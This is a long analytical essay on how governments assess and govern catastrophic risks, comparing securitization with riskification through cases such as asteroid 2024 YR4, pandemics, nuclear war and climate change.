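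Catastrophes that begin abroad present another difficulty, because the British impact score mainly measures domestic effects. The 2025 chart places a nuclear miscalculation between other countries in the "significant" band, one below a pandemic. That rating may be right for a limited exchange that disrupts trade and sends refugees to Europe. A larger war could put enough smoke into the atmosphere to ruin harvests worldwide, but the register does not distinguish between the two.

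*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, identifies ten hazards that could grow into a global or existential catastrophe. They include deadly pandemics, volcanic gases, nuclear weapons, international armed conflict, the disruption of infrastructure and harmful algal blooms. The selection started from a catalogue of 302 hazards that the office had compiled with the International Science Council, and drew on a literature review, expert consultation and 254 responses to a survey that asked which hazards could escalate this far. The report treats climate change and artificial intelligence separately, as processes that could create or amplify other hazards.

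The survey defines a global catastrophe by a common, admittedly arbitrary threshold, the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population. That is about 800 million people, or roughly a hundred times the share that COVID-19 killed. It concludes that systems for managing risk are built for events of known frequency and manageable severity and are "not fit for purpose" for worst cases. It recommends that governments give priority to the hazards most likely to escalate, whereas risk assessments usually favour the most frequent ones. Because the survey records expert opinion and provides no probabilities, a government can use it to decide which dangers to examine but not how to divide its money among them.

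Some governments have begun to examine global catastrophic risks. In 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required an assessment covering the next thirty years. Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues at the research organization RAND carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. Their *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden climate change and artificial intelligence. Britain's work is more scattered. A government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* mentions a separate departmental register of AI risks, which includes scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, so a government can track such a danger without charting it alongside hazards like floods.

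### May a government weigh extinction against other goods?

Some researchers think that better figures would not solve the problem. In *The need for a new narrative*, a background paper for the same UN office, Hanger-Kopp and Handmer point out that merchants developed the modern concept of risk to share commercial losses. The concept works well for house fires and lost ships, whose causes and costs are limited and well known. They also criticize ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. Its definition of risk, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", is broad enough to cover almost anything, but its users reduce uncertainty to a probability, ignore outliers and handle abrupt changes badly.

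Hanger-Kopp and Handmer's main objection is moral. They argue that existential risks cannot, by definition, be traded off against other objectives, because anyone who makes such a trade accepts the possibility of extinction. Yet people make such trades all the time. A government that compares the cost of cutting emissions with the cost of a damaged climate and decides to wait is trading part of the future for business as usual. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer doubt that environmental risk assessments do much more than legitimize decisions already taken.

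This is a fair criticism of assessments that hide the trade-off inside a formula, but it is much less convincing as a rule for action. Spending cannot reduce every existential risk to zero, and money used to look for asteroids is not available for preventing pandemics, so a government that refused to weigh existential risks against anything else would still have to weigh them against each other. The rule also resembles securitization, which makes it hard to count the cost of protection, although Hanger-Kopp and Handmer do not ask for emergency powers. They want more kinds of people to take part in the discussion, especially those most affected, and they suggest variations of the precautionary principle among the alternatives to conventional risk assessment.

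### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle makes precaution a general rule for governments, and it has a weak form and a strong form. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This removes a common excuse for delay, but a government can still satisfy the weak form by considering a measure, finding it too expensive and doing nothing.

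In 1998, scientists, lawyers and environmentalists meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. Under this version, people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. Those who want to carry out the activity bear the burden of proof. A company with a new pesticide would have to show that the pesticide is safe, whereas under the weak version regulators could still have to show that it is dangerous.

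The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option. Suppose a laboratory wants to study how animal viruses adapt to humans. A virus might escape and start a pandemic, so the principle forbids the research. But without the research the world might have no vaccine when such a virus appears naturally, so the principle also forbids banning it. Sunstein thinks people miss the contradiction because they look at only some of the dangers, usually the new and frightening ones.

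Per Sandin and colleagues defend the principle in *Five Charges Against the Precautionary Principle* (2002). They argue that governments should also apply it to precautionary measures, so that a ban that might do more harm than the activity it prohibits would not count as precaution. They add that the principle covers only dangers that there is some scientific reason to take seriously. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency test, under which a version of the principle that recommends a measure must not also rule it out. If a version fails, its user should require better evidence or more serious harm before the principle applies. In the laboratory case, this might mean ignoring remote possibilities on both sides until only one of the dangers remained.

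In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner instead restricts the principle to choices in which people should pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He argues that this rule makes sense when nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond the minimum that option guarantees, and the other options could lead to results they could not accept. The possible outcomes must also be realistic.

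The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, fits these conditions fairly well. When governments signed it, scientists were still investigating why a hole had opened over Antarctica. People could tolerate replacing the suspect chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, but not losing the ozone layer. The virus laboratory does not meet the conditions, because either choice might end in a pandemic. Gardiner's principle therefore does not apply. This is better than getting two contradictory answers from it, but it leaves the official who has to decide without guidance.

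Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also consider the costs and dangers of prevention. Both sides would act early against a grave danger when the remedy is cheap and safe, so they disagree less than their language suggests. The decision becomes harder as the possible catastrophe grows, because the remedies are often large too and may cause disasters of their own. Deciding which of those disasters are realistic requires at least a rough judgement of probability, which the precautionary principle was meant to make unnecessary.

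### Three layers of defence

A government can make it harder for a catastrophe to run its full course even if it cannot say how likely one is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg distinguish three layers of defence in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Their use of "resilience" is narrower than the usual one, which also covers things like a hospital's ability to work through a power cut. For an engineered virus, prevention would include secure laboratories, response would include rapid testing and quarantine, and resilience would include food stores and isolated communities that could survive if the other measures failed.

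Humanity becomes extinct only if all three layers fail. Suppose that prevention fails with probability 0.1, response with probability 0.2 and resilience with probability 0.05. If the failures are independent, meaning that one makes another no more likely, the chance of the final catastrophe is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of the three figures halves the result. A government that has done a great deal about prevention and nothing about food stores may therefore get more from its next million pounds by buying grain. This is the main practical argument for working on every layer.

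The low result depends heavily on independence. A war might damage laboratories, close hospitals and interrupt food supplies all at once. Suppose that response fails half the time when prevention has already failed, and that resilience fails in 40 per cent of the cases where both have failed. The chance of catastrophe is then

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02,

or 2 per cent, twenty times the earlier figure, although each layer's overall failure rate can be exactly the same as before. In the most extreme case, resilience fails only when the other two layers have failed as well, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 5 per cent. Halving the failure rate of response to 0.1 might then make no difference at all, because the same disasters would still defeat every layer.

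Layers can fail together when they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Before COVID-19, British officials based their worst-case pandemic scenario on influenza and expected influenza plans to work for other diseases that spread through the air. The Cabinet Office now reports that the scenarios cover all five routes by which diseases spread, and that the government has held its largest ever pandemic exercise. Physical connections can also make layers fail together. According to the UK government's 2026 guide, a national power cut could bring down water, communications and transport in a rapid "domino effect". In *National Security*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), was asked whether the country was protected against extreme weather, a cyber attack and a supply crisis at the same time. He answered that officials are encouraged to identify linked and compound risks whenever they update the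 national assessment, but gave no figure for how likely such combinations are.

Resilience also changes as disasters become larger. After an ordinary flood, the affected town gets help from places that stayed dry, but a global catastrophe may leave no unaffected place to send help. Stauffer and colleagues list the ability to affect many systems at once and to bypass established capacity for response and recovery among the features that dangerous hazards share. A country can store grain and generators, but it cannot count on its neighbours' stores, since they will need them too.

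### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile found a near-Earth asteroid, which they named 2024 YR4 and estimated to be between 40 and 90 metres across. Early calculations of its orbit showed a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The threat was dismissed within two months of the discovery, which gave governments an unusual chance to follow a possible disaster from start to finish.

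The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies set up on the recommendation of the United Nations, follows a fixed rule of issuing a notification when an object more than about 10 metres across has an impact probability above 1 per cent. It issued one for this asteroid on 29 January 2025. A second international group, which plans space missions against asteroids, also began to follow the asteroid because it might be larger than 50 metres. NASA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, while the European Space Agency's peaked at 2.8 per cent. Further observations then quickly lowered the estimates, and by 24 February NASA put the probability at 0.004 per cent.

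The probability rose because astronomers were measuring the asteroid's path more precisely, not because the asteroid had changed course. At first, they knew only that it would cross Earth's neighbourhood somewhere along a very long line. If each position on that line is equally likely, which is a simplification, the chance of a collision is the share of the line that Earth covers. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so a probability of 1 per cent corresponds to a line of about 1.3 million kilometres. Better measurements shortened the line, and Earth covered a growing share of it as long as it was still on the line. At 3.1 per cent, the line was about 410,000 kilometres long. Further measurements then shortened it until it no longer included Earth, and the probability collapsed. People who saw the daily figures in the news could easily have thought that the danger was growing.

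An asteroid of that size could devastate a city but not threaten humanity. The warning network estimated that blast damage might reach 50 kilometres from the point of impact. Asteroids more than a kilometre across could threaten humanity, and NASA estimates that astronomers have already found over 95 per cent of those near Earth.

Neither Corry nor the space agencies described the episode as riskification, so applying the word is an interpretation, but it fits in several ways. The agencies did not claim that survival was at stake or ask for exceptional powers. They followed a threshold agreed before this asteroid was discovered, and they relied on permanent programmes that address the conditions that make a disaster possible, such as gaps in the catalogue of known objects. In 2022, NASA had also deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its orbit, which gave governments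 some evidence that they could deflect a dangerous one. Impacts remain possible, and the search for asteroids continues.

Precaution also played a part. The asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint for telescopes to follow until 2028. If the danger had not been ruled out before the asteroid faded from view, governments would have had to choose between preparing a mission against an asteroid that would probably miss and waiting three years for better measurements, which would have left only four years before the possible impact.

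The case would have fitted poorly into the British register. The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2025* on 16 January, thirteen days before the notification, with no entry for asteroid impacts. The possible collision was also almost eight years away, beyond the register's five-year horizon. Astronomers did not need the register, because they could calculate the probability of impact from the laws of motion and refine it with each new observation. Nobody can calculate such a probability for an engineered virus, so officials would have to decide what counts as a warning without one.

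## Which mode suits slow catastrophes without an enemy

Many catastrophic dangers develop slowly, and nobody intends them. Soils wear out over generations, bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and the climate warms while people heat their homes and drive to work. These dangers are larger than asteroid 2024 YR4, but they have no set date, whereas astronomers could name the exact day on which the asteroid might hit Earth. Some scholars think that governments should treat these slow dangers as risks and spend decades changing the conditions that produce them. Others, including the late Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, argue that human survival will get the priority it needs only if governments treat it as a matter of security.

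### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Research on existential risk, as well as securitization theory, supports the long-term approach. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) object that researchers have concentrated on spectacular events that could kill everyone directly, such as a nuclear war or a supervolcanic eruption. They describe a "boring apocalypse", in which a civilization might instead decline slowly as several unremarkable failures worsen one another, then collapse under a shock it would once have survived. Their evidence comes from studies of past civilizations, which suggest that even a small outside shock can bring down a fragile society.

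Liu and colleagues divide risk into three parts. The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness within society that makes people more likely to succumb, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the point of contact between the two, in this case the fact that the houses stand in an earthquake zone. An earthquake does little harm in an empty desert or beneath a well-built city, so they write the relation as a product:

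existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

They do not put numbers into the formula, but it can be tried on a smaller danger. Suppose that a country gets 60 per cent of its food from one variety of wheat. Five plant diseases could each destroy the crop, each with a 1 per cent chance in any year, and the country could replace only half of the lost harvest from stores and imports. Ignoring the small chance of two diseases in the same year, the expected shortfall is

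0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.015,

or 1.5 per cent of the food supply a year. If breeders make the wheat resistant to one of the diseases, the shortfall drops to 1.2 per cent. If the government enlarges its stores until it can replace three quarters of a lost harvest, the shortfall drops to 0.75 per cent, because the grain helps whichever disease strikes. With only one disease to worry about, however, a resistant variety would remove the danger altogether. Reducing vulnerability therefore has the greatest advantage when many different events could start the same disaster. When a single event accounts for most of the danger, a government may do better to attack the hazard.

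Vulnerability and exposure resemble Corry's constitutive causes. Badly built houses in an earthquake zone, for example, make a disaster possible but don't start it. The hazard is closer to a direct cause. The match is imperfect because Liu and colleagues list extreme climate change and the existence of nuclear weapons as examples of exposure, although both can also cause harm directly. Their scheme is more useful as a checklist of places to intervene than as a strict division of causes.

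They also classify vulnerabilities by how they come about. Some are part of being human, such as the need for regular food and water. Others result from omission, such as the lack of a working defence against asteroids, or from negligence, as when farmers worldwide depend on the same few crops. A few are intentional. For example, the United States keeps nuclear forces that it could launch on a warning of attack because this readiness strengthens deterrence, even though the warning might be false. Such a vulnerability is hard to remove because powerful people consider it useful.

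Liu and colleagues accept that this approach cannot protect against some hazards. If a physics experiment accidentally made Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, sturdier institutions would not help, so the only defence would be to prevent the accident. They also warn that attempts to reduce vulnerability may create new dangers. They do not estimate how likely a boring apocalypse is, so they cannot establish that governments should worry more about slow decline than about nuclear war. But their paper does give governments a good reason to ask whether a society that has averted one spectacular disaster remains fragile in other ways.

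### Five arguments for riskification

A government with emergency powers can ration fuel or close a coal mine, and both measures would act on the causes of warming. Wæver's objection that a warming atmosphere has no will to break or deter is therefore too narrow, because it rests on the premise that security measures work only against an opponent. The objection does count against sending the army or looking for a foreign culprit.

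A danger without an enemy can also acquire one. *Our way of life is not up for negotiation!* (Corry and McLaren, 2023) describes an "inverted" form of climate security in which people present climate policy, rather than climate change, as the existential threat. They want to protect a way of life that depends on fossil fuels, and they use the threat to justify extraordinary measures. A campaigner who presents warming as an emergency may therefore face opponents who make the same kind of claim about a fuel tax.

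Another argument for riskification is that emergency measures only interrupt harm caused by ordinary activities. Overfishing and deforestation happen under normal rules, which an emergency measure suspends for a time, so the harm would start again once the rules were restored. This is convincing where the harm comes from everyday habits, but a permanent programme may also fail to change those habits. Liu and colleagues give the example of New Orleans, which lies between the Gulf of Mexico, a lake and the Mississippi. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the US government spent billions rebuilding the city and encouraged residents to return, although it would remain unsafe even with better defences. People had legitimate reasons to stay, including history and identity. Deciding how much danger those reasons justify is a matter for ordinary politics, so the argument supports lasting public choice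 as much as riskification.

Long timescales also favour riskification. If replacing power stations or changing farming takes forty years, no emergency can last long enough, and the programme has to survive many changes of government. If there is an election every four years and each new government has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the programme, the chance that it survives all ten elections is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If each government has a 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. Small differences in political durability therefore compound, and a programme run by an established agency probably has better odds than one that depends on a particular leader's alarm.

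Some evidence on durability comes from *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021). In 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on emerging technologies in governments, international bodies, companies and civil society. They asked one of them why the International Health Regulations, the rules on how countries handle outbreaks, exist when governments are so short-sighted. The interviewee said that people naturally concentrate on what is in front of them. Nathan and Hyams take this to mean that a policy with money and staff behind it gains momentum. But a senior epidemiologist told them that public health agencies in Britain and the United States struggle to get steady funding, so an agency may outlast several governments and still be unable to do its work.

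The time argument also depends on emergency measures ending when the emergency does, but they may last, because a sudden fright can lead governments to create lasting institutions. The same epidemiologist recalled that Americans changed how they thought about domestic security only after the attacks of September 2001, and feared that the world would take pandemics seriously only after a disaster. This suggests that emergencies can start long-term programmes, though waiting for one is dangerous.

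Rivals may cooperate more easily on a danger they treat as a shared risk than on one they treat as a threat. A government that calls another state a threat makes that state the problem, whereas both can admit that a faulty warning system might start a war neither wants. They can then repair their systems without agreeing on who is to blame for their rivalry. The argument is weaker when protection is scarce or looks like preparation for war. A health security expert told Nathan and Hyams that governments that produce something needed in a crisis will serve their own citizens first, whatever they have agreed. A missile shield may reduce one country's vulnerability, but its rival may fear that the country now feels safe enough to attack. Rivals can probably cooperate on a shared risk when the remedy helps both, or at least when neither loses an advantage.

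### Sears's existential security

Sears set out the opposing view in *Existential Security* (2020), whose abstract appears on a memorial page, *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023*. He was concerned with dangers that arise from human action and could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to human extinction. He argued that security means protecting some referent object from threats to its survival. Since people can now destroy humankind, he thought security policy should make the survival of humankind its central purpose.

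Sears compared existential security with two older frameworks, national security and human security. National security protects the state, mainly against other states, and relies on armed force and the balance of power. These methods cannot protect a country from a danger that would destroy every country, and they may increase that danger, as when a state builds more nuclear weapons to feel safer and its rival does the same. Human security protects individual people, but Sears thought that it too had serious limitations, possibly because a government concerned with individual needs could reasonably put malaria, which kills people every year, ahead of a small chance of extinction. Existential security would give extinction priority because its referent object is humankind as a whole.

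The memorial essay *Nathan Sears* connects this idea with his wider view of international relations. Scholars usually identify great powers by their armies or status, but Sears wanted to identify them by their ability to destroy the world. By his measure, only China, Russia and the United States qualified. He also thought that destructive technology had outgrown the nation state, because protection was still organized nationally even though destruction could now be planetary.

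Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, explain that Sears adopted the Copenhagen School's grammar, including its exceptional measures. The cases in his doctoral dissertation, which illustrate the scale of these measures, include the attempt to place atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946 and the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972. Such controls are exceptional because they set aside the rule of international politics that states decide for themselves about their weapons. Unlike searches without a warrant, they do not necessarily suspend anyone's civil rights.

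Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, applies Sears's framework to nuclear weapons. He argues that deterrence cannot provide existential security because one failure could be irreversible. He cites a war game about Taiwan, run by teams from two American research institutions, in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a large nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. This result casts doubt on the assumption that leaders could control escalation, though it does not give the probability of a real war. He thinks existential security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons. He also wants the great powers to move towards "common security", in which rivals seek safety together rather than against one another.

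Lewis-Jones admits that governments will adopt existential security only if they see it as part of their own national security. In principle they should, since a state cannot survive a catastrophe that destroys civilization. He thinks nuclear powers resist this conclusion partly because their weapons have become part of their identity. Existential security therefore depends on the national outlook it is supposed to replace.

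### Whether the language of risk is too weak

Sears's position becomes more attractive if the language of risk fails to get governments to act. According to RUSI's *Climate Change and Security*, security differs from other policy areas because states justify their existence by providing it. Boulton (2022), in *An Introduction to PLAN E*, observes that people often call climate change and ecological collapse existential threats, yet governments handle them as questions of science policy and governance. *Ecological Security* describes another argument for securitization, that millions of deaths a year from pollution and environmental change are enough to justify emergency treatment. It adds that securitization need not put the armed forces in charge.

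Nathan and Hyams's interviews suggest how a risk can lose out in ordinary budgeting. One interviewee said that when a health ministry asked for money for "preparedness", the treasury would ask what the word meant and what return to expect, and financial officials had no standard definition. Another compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have little time for anything but the next task. A minister who spoke of national survival might get past both obstacles.

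Yet stronger language can put officials off. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and sounds too remote to officials who deal with risk. He or she suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to their existing ideas. Another hoped that within a few years he could tell a four-star general that he worked on existential risk without being taken for a "doomsday prepper". Someone who works to influence legislators had more success with a quiet approach. He persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress and helped change a few words in a directive, which directed a significant sum to research on the ethics of the problem.

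Sixteen interviews are too few to show which language works best, and the phrase that scared leaders was itself about risk. But the interviews suggest that how extreme a claim is may matter as much as whether it is framed as a risk or a threat. Officials can stop listening when a risk sounds too extreme, whereas a familiar threat can be one that an existing department already handles.

The research behind *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* poses a more serious problem for the argument. In his dissertation, Sears studied "macrosecuritization", in which something larger than a single state is said to need protection, and asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action on behalf of humankind. He found that the great powers decide the outcome. They may be able to agree on what to do if they accept a story about the danger to humanity, but if each believes a story about the danger from its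 rival, "fear of 'the Other'" outweighs fear of the shared catastrophe. His cases indicate that the language of survival is not enough to produce action on this scale, though it may still be necessary.

### When speed or a single actor decides the outcome

The case for securitization is stronger when a short delay could be disastrous. If the number of people infected with a new virus doubles every three days and nobody intervenes, it will double seven times in three weeks, a 128-fold increase. Three weeks is only about 0.2 per cent of a thirty-year programme to replace coal-fired power stations. Delay matters for that programme too, but no single month is likely to decide whether it succeeds.

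Even a fast danger does not always require exceptional measures. Parliament can decide in advance when officials may close schools, and under what supervision, just as astronomers had agreed on a threshold before they found the asteroid 2024 YR4. Officials can then act within hours without breaking a rule or needing extraordinary powers. Such preparation is a form of riskification. It fails when events go beyond what the rules anticipated, and a leader may then have to choose between acting without authority and acting too late.

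When a threat comes from a single identifiable actor, it also makes sense to attack the hazard itself, because, in the terms used by Liu and colleagues, that one hazard accounts for nearly all the risk. If the police know that one group has made a dangerous virus and plans to release it next week, arresting the group will remove most of the immediate danger. Checks on future sales of laboratory equipment will not stop this attack. But the equipment and the knowledge will remain after the arrests, so the government will still need a long-term programme against the next group. Officials may also have identified the wrong people, a mistake that is easier to make in a hurry.

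### Hobson and Corry's reply

Hobson and Corry welcome Sears's work as one of the first attempts to bring an explicit theory of security into the study of existential risk. The field had been concerned with security for years, but most of its researchers treated security as obviously good and risks as plain facts. Such ideas were also reaching politicians, and Hobson and Corry mention that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met AI industry leaders in 2023 to discuss existential risks. However, Hobson and Corry object to Sears's framework on three grounds.

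Hobson and Corry are first concerned about the word "humanity", which can give the impression that everyone is equally exposed and equally responsible. A farmer on a flood-prone coast may suffer most from a warming climate and have done very little to cause it. Cremer and Kemp raise a similar concern about unequal exposure. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilization have also often excluded others from it, treating them as "savages" who belonged to nature. Hobson and Corry fear that whoever defines humanity will also decide how to protect it, and that powerful states will pass off their own interests as everyone's.

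Hobson and Corry also argue that Sears replaces threats with risks in securitization theory, as though Corry's distinction between the two did not matter. If a government may use exceptional measures against every condition that makes a harm possible, it is hard to say where its powers should stop. Hobson and Corry's wider warning about extending security in this way also bears on the objection that risk management itself produces emergency rule.

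Hobson and Corry's last objection is to Sears's assumption that the logic of security remains the same whether it protects a state or the species. Wæver took that logic from the way governments had spoken about national security since the 1940s, especially in the United States, and they doubt that it can be separated from sovereign states and their enemies. They worry that governments will extend national security practices to a planetary scale. In their worst case, the claim to secure the planet assumes a global state, although no legitimate one exists, and the powers and institutions that dominate international politics would do the protecting.

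Hobson and Corry's objections are conceptual, with support from history. No one has put existential security into practice, so they cannot show that it would lead to domination. They also do not say which arrangements would produce urgent cooperation without existential security, and they leave open whether it would bring necessary collective measures or erode normal politics. But they establish that describing humankind as endangered is a political act, and that Sears's framework needs an account of who may speak for humankind.

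### What Sears can answer

Sears has a fairly good answer on responsibility. A policy can protect all of humankind and still demand more from some states than from others. The abstracts in *Nathan A Sears 1987 2023* refer explicitly to the great powers' unequal power and "differential responsibility". For example, a treaty could require the states with the largest arsenals to disarm first because they created the danger. This answer works less well for exposure, because a framework that counts only the survival of the species may give little weight to a disaster that kills millions of poor people but leaves civilization intact.

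He anticipated part of the objection about scale. He warned that the national security frame could make existential threats worse, and he distinguished between securitization for humanity and securitization for the nation. But he recognized that no world authority can declare and provide security on behalf of humankind, so the great powers do it between them. Hobson and Corry fear this arrangement, and current attitudes among governments may make it worse. *Progressive and regressive securitisation* describes an earlier period of humanitarianism and cooperation as flawed but not worthless, and contrasts it with a present in which leaders again speak routinely of the existential threat from "the Other".

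Sears is weakest on the difference between threats and risks. He applies the same term, "anthropogenic existential threats", to nuclear war and climate change. The term fits nuclear missiles ready for launch, since a few identifiable people could use them within minutes, but it does not fit global warming, because nobody can remove its causes in one act of defence. Limiting existential security to dangers that resemble the missiles would make his framework more coherent, but it would then no longer cover most slow catastrophes.

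### McDonald's ecological security

The Australian scholar Matt McDonald approaches the dispute differently, by asking whose security is at stake. Avoiding the word "security" may no longer be possible. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) notes that many government agencies and international institutions already treat climate change as a security issue. In McDonald's essay *Ecological Security*, the practical consequences depend on what people want to protect. Those who want to protect the nation may adapt to a warmer climate and even prepare their armed forces for conflict, while those who want to protect vulnerable people everywhere have more reason to cut emissions.

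McDonald (2018), in *Climate change and security*, proposes "ecological security", which aims at the resilience of ecosystems. It gives particular weight to the needs of the most vulnerable, namely people in developing countries, future generations and other living beings. If a wetland were drying out, a defence ministry might worry that the drought would drive refugees across the border, and an aid agency might bring water to the villages. A government committed to ecological security would try to preserve the wetland for the villagers, their grandchildren, and the birds and fish.

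McDonald keeps the word "security", and perhaps some of its political weight, but the measures he favours look more like riskification. Ecosystems become resilient through long-term changes in how people use land, water and energy, and these changes do not require an enemy. His concern for the most vulnerable also addresses Hobson and Corry's point about unequal exposure better than a general appeal to humanity does.

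Choosing what to protect does not remove conflicts between the things that need protecting. A hydroelectric dam may help future generations by cutting emissions but destroy a river that fish and today's villagers depend on. Somebody must decide between them, and neither fish nor future people can take part. McDonald's proposal therefore has a problem similar to the one Hobson and Corry found in "humanity", because those who speak for an ecosystem may confuse its needs with their own interests.

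Institutions are a further difficulty. McDonald (2024), in *Climate change, security and the institutional prospects for ecological security*, reports that scholars have steadily shifted from studying only how climate change affects existing institutions towards studying the natural world itself. Governments still answer mainly to living citizens within their borders. Even a finance minister who accepted McDonald's ethics would have trouble defending large payments to benefit foreign wetlands or people born in 2150. Ecological security offers a defensible aim for both riskification and securitization, but it will need institutions that can represent those who have no vote.

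### Five dangers compared

Judging by the arguments above, three features of a danger affect which mode fits it. The faster a danger develops, the less governments can do once it appears. An adversary gives them someone to deter or arrest, but may also draw them into a contest that makes the danger worse. Where the causes lie affects whether governments can remove the danger in one action or must change how a society works. The table applies these features to five dangers. Its entries are judgements based on those arguments, and a single danger can call for different modes at different stages.

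| Danger | Speed of onset | Adversary | Location of the causes | Where riskification fits | Where securitization fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Global warming** | Decades | None | Energy use, farming and transport in every country | Throughout, since the causes are part of daily life | Poorly, though emergency powers could speed up particular measures |
| **Failure of a staple crop** | Years of growing dependence, then a single season | Usually none | Uniform crops, small food stores and fragile trade | Before the failure, through varied crops and larger stores | Briefly, if hunger overwhelms existing plans |
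| **Natural pandemic** | Weeks | None | A new virus, dense travel and weak health systems | Before the outbreak, and during it under rules agreed in advance | Only if the outbreak goes beyond those rules |
| **Planned release of a virus by a known group** | Days or weeks | One identifiable group | The group's plan, along with access to equipment and knowledge | Before the plot and after the arrests | While the group is still able to act |
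| **Nuclear war between rivals** | Minutes or hours after a launch | Each side sees the other as one | Weapons, launch procedures and political rivalry | In advance, through safer procedures and reliable warning systems | For arms control in the name of humankind; in the name of the nation, it may increase the danger |

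## What happened when climate change was framed as a threat and as a risk

Researchers have compared securitization and riskification more directly for climate change than for most other dangers. They have mainly studied what politicians, soldiers and campaigners have said since about 1990. At first they disagreed over whether anyone had securitized the climate.

### Corry's rereading of the climate debate

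Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde concluded in 1998 that attempts to securitize the environment had failed. Von Lucke, Wellmann and Diez explain in *Klimakämpfe* (2014), a comparative study in German, that no government had suspended democratic rules or taken military action against polluters. Other scholars, including Floyd and Maria Julia Trombetta, thought this test too strict and argued that a securitization succeeds if it makes possible policies that would not otherwise have existed.

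In 2012, Corry reread studies that had found a securitization of climate change and argued that much of what they described was instead riskification. People who linked the climate to security often spoke of harm that might come decades later, and they asked for lasting programmes to cut emissions and prepare for the effects. By his three criteria, such claims are closer to risk than to threat. This would explain why extensive talk of security had led to few emergency measures.

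Corry reinterpreted other scholars' findings and did not collect his own sample, so his article cannot show how common each kind of claim was. Because he also developed the model through the climate debate, its good fit with that debate is not an independent test.

### Six framings of one danger

Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann, at the University of Tübingen in Germany, gathered new evidence between about 2012 and 2015. As a first step, *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) classifies statements about the climate by what the speaker wants to protect (a territory, individual people or the planet) and by whether the speaker describes an immediate, identifiable threat or a more distant and diffuse risk. This gives six framings, each with its typical remedies.

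| What needs protection | Framed as a threat | Framed as a risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Territorial: a state or region** | Shortages of water and food will cause conflicts that endanger states. Governments intervene in unstable regions, if necessary with troops. | Scenarios show that such conflicts are possible. Governments and armed forces make contingency plans. |
| **Individual: people and communities** | Drought, hunger and disease endanger people's lives. Aid agencies build dams or help communities move. | Statistics show that some groups are especially likely to suffer. Governments set up early warning and insurance. |
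| **Planetary: the ecosystem as a whole** | Emissions are destroying ecosystems. Governments impose drastic limits at once, such as a moratorium on greenhouse gases. | Warming may upset the ecological balance in unforeseeable ways. Governments gradually move the economy to cleaner energy. |

Von Lucke and his co-authors describe the two columns as ends of a continuum, and many statements fall between them. Apocalyptic language, which Chris Methmann and Delf Rothe have studied in climate politics, can appear in either column. In 2013, President Barack Obama urged Congress to agree on a market-based climate policy and promised to act through his cabinet if it did not. Von Lucke and his co-authors class this as planetary risk because he wanted a gradual change to sustainable energy. Risk is the better label because Obama proposed to use the ordinary authority of government departments, although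 a president's offer to act without the legislature also sounds a little like a claim to exceptional powers.

Unlike Corry, the Tübingen researchers count both columns as securitization. They adopt Trombetta's test of whether the security debate led to policies that people would otherwise have rejected or considered illegitimate. When they report a successful securitization, Corry might call the same episode riskification.

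They also expected threat language to favour adaptation, meaning preparation for a warmer climate, and risk language to favour cuts in emissions. This follows from Corry's distinction between causes if the harm is a war over water, because warming is then a condition that makes the war possible. It follows less easily if the harm is a flooded town, because warming is then closer to a direct cause, and a riskifying government might adapt by moving houses and improving the drains. Their own grid puts early warning and insurance, which are also forms of adaptation, in the risk column. A country's preference for adaptation therefore doesn't show which mode its government has used.

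### How the Tübingen project compared four countries

The project compared two rich industrial countries, Germany and the United States, and two emerging economies, Mexico and Turkey. Germany and Mexico had a reputation for leading on climate policy, and the United States and Turkey for holding back. *The Securitisation of Climate Change* (2016), IBEI's announcement of a seminar by Diez, presented this choice of countries as a way to address a "Western bias" in earlier research.

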